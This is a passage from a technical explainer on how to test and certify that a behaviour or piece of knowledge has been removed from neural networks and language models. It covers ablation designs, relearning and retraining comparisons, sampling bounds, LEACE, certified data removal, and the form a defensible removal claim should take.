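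A faster version splits the search into smaller ones by following the causal graph, and the split provably loses no causes. Its performance depends on how dense the graph is, so transformers would probably be difficult, because most of their components can affect all later ones. A search guided by a score also has trouble with perfect duplicates, because deleting the first few doesn't change the score. Finding most of the causes may be good enough for an explanation, but missing even one route can be enough for a removal to fail.

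### Interventions on components

In this table, a positive result is a fall in the behaviour, or a recovery in the case of denoising.

| Design | What it varies | A positive result supports | A negative result supports | Counterexample to a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | One component | The component is needed on these inputs | The rest of the network is enough without it | A in the parallel network has no effect when deleted, yet can produce Y alone |
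| Joint ablation | Several components at once | This deletion stops the behaviour on these inputs | At least one route avoids the set | In the XOR network, a second deletion undoes the effect of the first |
| Conditional ablation | One more component after the first set is gone | The component now supports the behaviour | No tested component is needed by itself | Two backups that are each enough hide each other |
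| Freezing backups | One set deleted, others held at their intact values | The deleted set is a cause | The remaining components and the frozen outputs are enough | In the backup network, Y returns once B is free to respond |
| Denoising | One clean activation placed in a corrupted run | The activation is enough, given the later components | It is not enough in that corrupted run | A dormant backup's clean activation restores nothing |
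| Cutting a whole layer | The entire residual stream at one depth | The answer depended on information passing that point | The replacement carried the same information, or the answer did not depend on the prompt | A behaviour with a hundred routes would also stop |

One way to cut a whole layer is to ablate its attention heads and MLP, but this leaves the residual stream in place, so information from earlier layers still reaches later ones. Another is to overwrite the entire residual stream at every position with values from another prompt. This cuts every route from the original prompt, and the later layers process the other prompt instead. Even a highly redundant behaviour should then stop, which makes the method a useful check that the measurement works. But it can't remove one capability selectively, because it cuts the routes used by all the others too.

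Joint ablation comes closest to a direct test of removal, because researchers can test the edited network they intend to use. Conditional ablation and denoising are better for deciding what to include in the joint ablation. Freezing particular components can show how much of the compensation comes from them, if researchers compare the results with and without the freeze.

The choice of replacement value limits what all of these designs can certify, so a claim about deletion should rest on a test of the change that the final network will contain. If the developers will set weights to zero, a successful resample ablation is only indirect evidence for that claim.

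### Tests of the whole model

For the designs below, a positive result means that the behaviour, or a trace of it, appears.

| Design | What it varies | A positive result supports | A negative result supports | Counterexample to a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Prompts | The model can still produce the behaviour | The behaviour is absent or rare on prompts of this kind | A filter that lowers the logits of the forgotten answers |
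| Fine-tuning tests | Data, settings and amount of training | The knowledge survived, if the training data could not have taught it | This training did not bring it back | Each fact has its own inhibitor, so retraining on some facts leaves the rest hidden |
| Comparison with a never-taught model | Whether training included the material | An influence of the material remains, if other differences cannot explain the gap | The models match on these measures, within the variation between retrained models | A dormant route that none of the measures activates |
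| Training without the material | The original training data | The model learned the behaviour from something else, or the filter missed some material | The retained data did not teach the behaviour in a form the tests detect | The model can work out the fact from what remains, in a way the tests did not try |

Yang and Yeung built the filter in the first row. They took 45 models that knew the facts meant to be forgotten and only subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers. Their main screen accepted 28 of these models, and 12 still passed when they added their other output tests, even though all of the knowledge was intact. Relearning would expose this filter immediately, so combining the first two designs in the table is much stronger than either alone.

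A comparison with never-taught models depends on how much those models vary. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference model three times in each of five model families, and the tolerances they derived ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. Using each family's own tolerance, they could certify 38 of 820 unlearned models, but 29 of the 38 came from the family with the most variation. With the smallest tolerance applied to every family, only four models passed. More variation among the retrained models makes the test easier to pass, so any claim based on this comparison should use a fixed tolerance and report the number of retrained models.

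Training without the material gives the best evidence that a model never learned from it. But the model may still learn a fact that the retained data imply. Yang and Yeung estimate in advance how much this matters. They give the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt, then compare its loss on the fact with the loss of a model that was taught the fact. If the evidence makes the fact almost as easy to predict as training on the fact did, leaving the fact out will achieve little. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between retrained and taught models.

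### What random sampling adds

Testing more prompts can't cover an infinite range, but it can limit how common failures are. Let $p$ be the probability that a random prompt brings the behaviour back. The probability that $n$ independent prompts all fail to do so is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound after $n$ tests without a single recovery:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

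If 3,000 tests find no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to two in a million, about the size of the pockets that Uddin and colleagues found in small networks, would take 1.5 million tests without a failure.

The tests have to be independent. One of Yang and Yeung's methods for choosing between unlearned models never picked a model made with gradient ascent or NPO in 45 trials, which gives an upper bound of 6.4% on how often it would pick one. But the trials used only nine models. If trials on the same model tend to turn out alike, there are effectively only nine independent results, and the bound rises to 28.3%.

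The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Testing three thousand ordinary English questions does not bound how often Hindi questions would elicit the knowledge, and someone trying to recover it will not choose prompts at random. The bound also depends on how a failure is defined, because a prompt that yields the answer once in a hundred attempts would usually pass if tried only once.

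Random sampling is even less reassuring for interventions. Suppose researchers have edited GPT-2 small to remove a behaviour, and ablating 3,000 random triples of its heads never restores it. The upper bound on the share of triples that would restore it is again 0.1%, but there are 487,344 triples, so nearly 500 of them might still do so, and any one of them could be enough for an attacker or a later round of training to bring the behaviour back.

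### What proofs cover

A proof can cover a whole range of cases without testing each one, but it usually establishes a narrower claim than removal. LEACE edits a network's activations so that their covariance with a chosen concept's labels is zero on the data used. No linear classifier can then predict the concept from those activations better than one that always gives the same answer.

The proof does not extend to non-linear readers. Suppose an activation $x$ is +1 or −1 equally often when a concept is present, and always 0 when it is absent. Its average is 0 in both cases, so the covariance is zero and a linear classifier learns nothing. But

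$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Two neurons are enough to compute this, and the later MLP layers of a transformer contain thousands. LEACE can therefore guarantee that linear probes will fail at the edited layer, while the network itself may still be able to use the concept.

Certified data removal, which Chuan Guo, Tom Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares whole models. For any set $Z$ of possible models, it requires

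$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(\text{unlearned model is in } Z)}{\Pr(\text{retrained model is in } Z)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

where the probabilities come from randomness in training. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining without the deleted record, or the reverse. For simple linear models, the method takes one calculated step towards the weights that training without the record would have produced. Random noise added during training hides the small error that remains.

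This is a strong guarantee, because nobody who sees the weights can reliably tell whether the record was ever there. But the proof needs assumptions such as a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Yang and Yeung note that such guarantees do not apply to the full set of weights in a language model.

Developers can also organise training so that exact removal is possible. For example, they can train separate models on separate parts of the data, then retrain only the model whose part contained a deleted record. The result has the same distribution as if the record had never been used, which Xu and colleagues call exact unlearning.

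Removing data does not necessarily remove a capability. A guarantee that one document's influence was removed is little evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of chemistry if a thousand other documents teach the same reactions. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the target. The model would then keep the knowledge even if the proof of removal were correct.

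### The form of a defensible claim

Xu and colleagues propose a rule for empirical removal claims that has the universal form described above. Researchers first list the paths by which the target could show itself, the conditions under which they will test, and the times at which they will test again. For path $p$, condition $a$ and time $h$, let $V_{p,a,h}$ be the remaining influence of the target. The model passes only if

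$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p \quad \text{for every listed } p,\, a \text{ and } h$$

and if its retained abilities and its other behaviour also stay within set limits. The researchers have to fix all the limits before they see the results. An average won't do, because one open path is enough for the behaviour to return.

The claim is unsupported for any untested path, so a report should list untested paths separately from those that passed or failed. Xu and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of paths tested and passed, but they warn that anyone can change this share by dividing one path into several. The share also omits any path that nobody thought to list, such as an undiscovered backup.

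Tests that try to recover knowledge also need controls on material the model never saw. If a test involves fine-tuning or compression, researchers should apply the same change to the reference model before comparing the two models.

The claim should also specify whether it covers only the weights or a whole product with stored documents and a memory. Xu and colleagues review an experiment in which deleting the target from an AI agent's memory and unlearning it from the weights reduced retrieval of the target to zero, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about it.

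For a language model that had memorised a novel, a claim with these parts might read:

> After the listed heads and neurons were zeroed, the model reproduced no passage of 50 or more words from the novel in 3,000 independent tests on English prompts from the stated set, with one attempt per prompt. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. It also reproduced none in another 3,000 tests that each ablated one more head, chosen at random from those remaining. After up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on half of the chapters, it predicted the other half no better than three models never trained on the novel that were given the same fine-tuning, within a tolerance fixed in advance. The tests did not cover ablating two or more of the remaining heads, other languages, compressed copies of the model, or longer fine-tuning.

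This supports the claim of removal only within the listed ranges and, for the sampled parts, only up to the stated failure rate. With only the first test, the developers could say that the edit suppressed the behaviour to below 0.1% on those prompts, but not that it removed the novel. If a later test found the text after two further ablations, the suppression claim would still be true, but it would give no reason to expect the text to stay hidden after other changes to the network.
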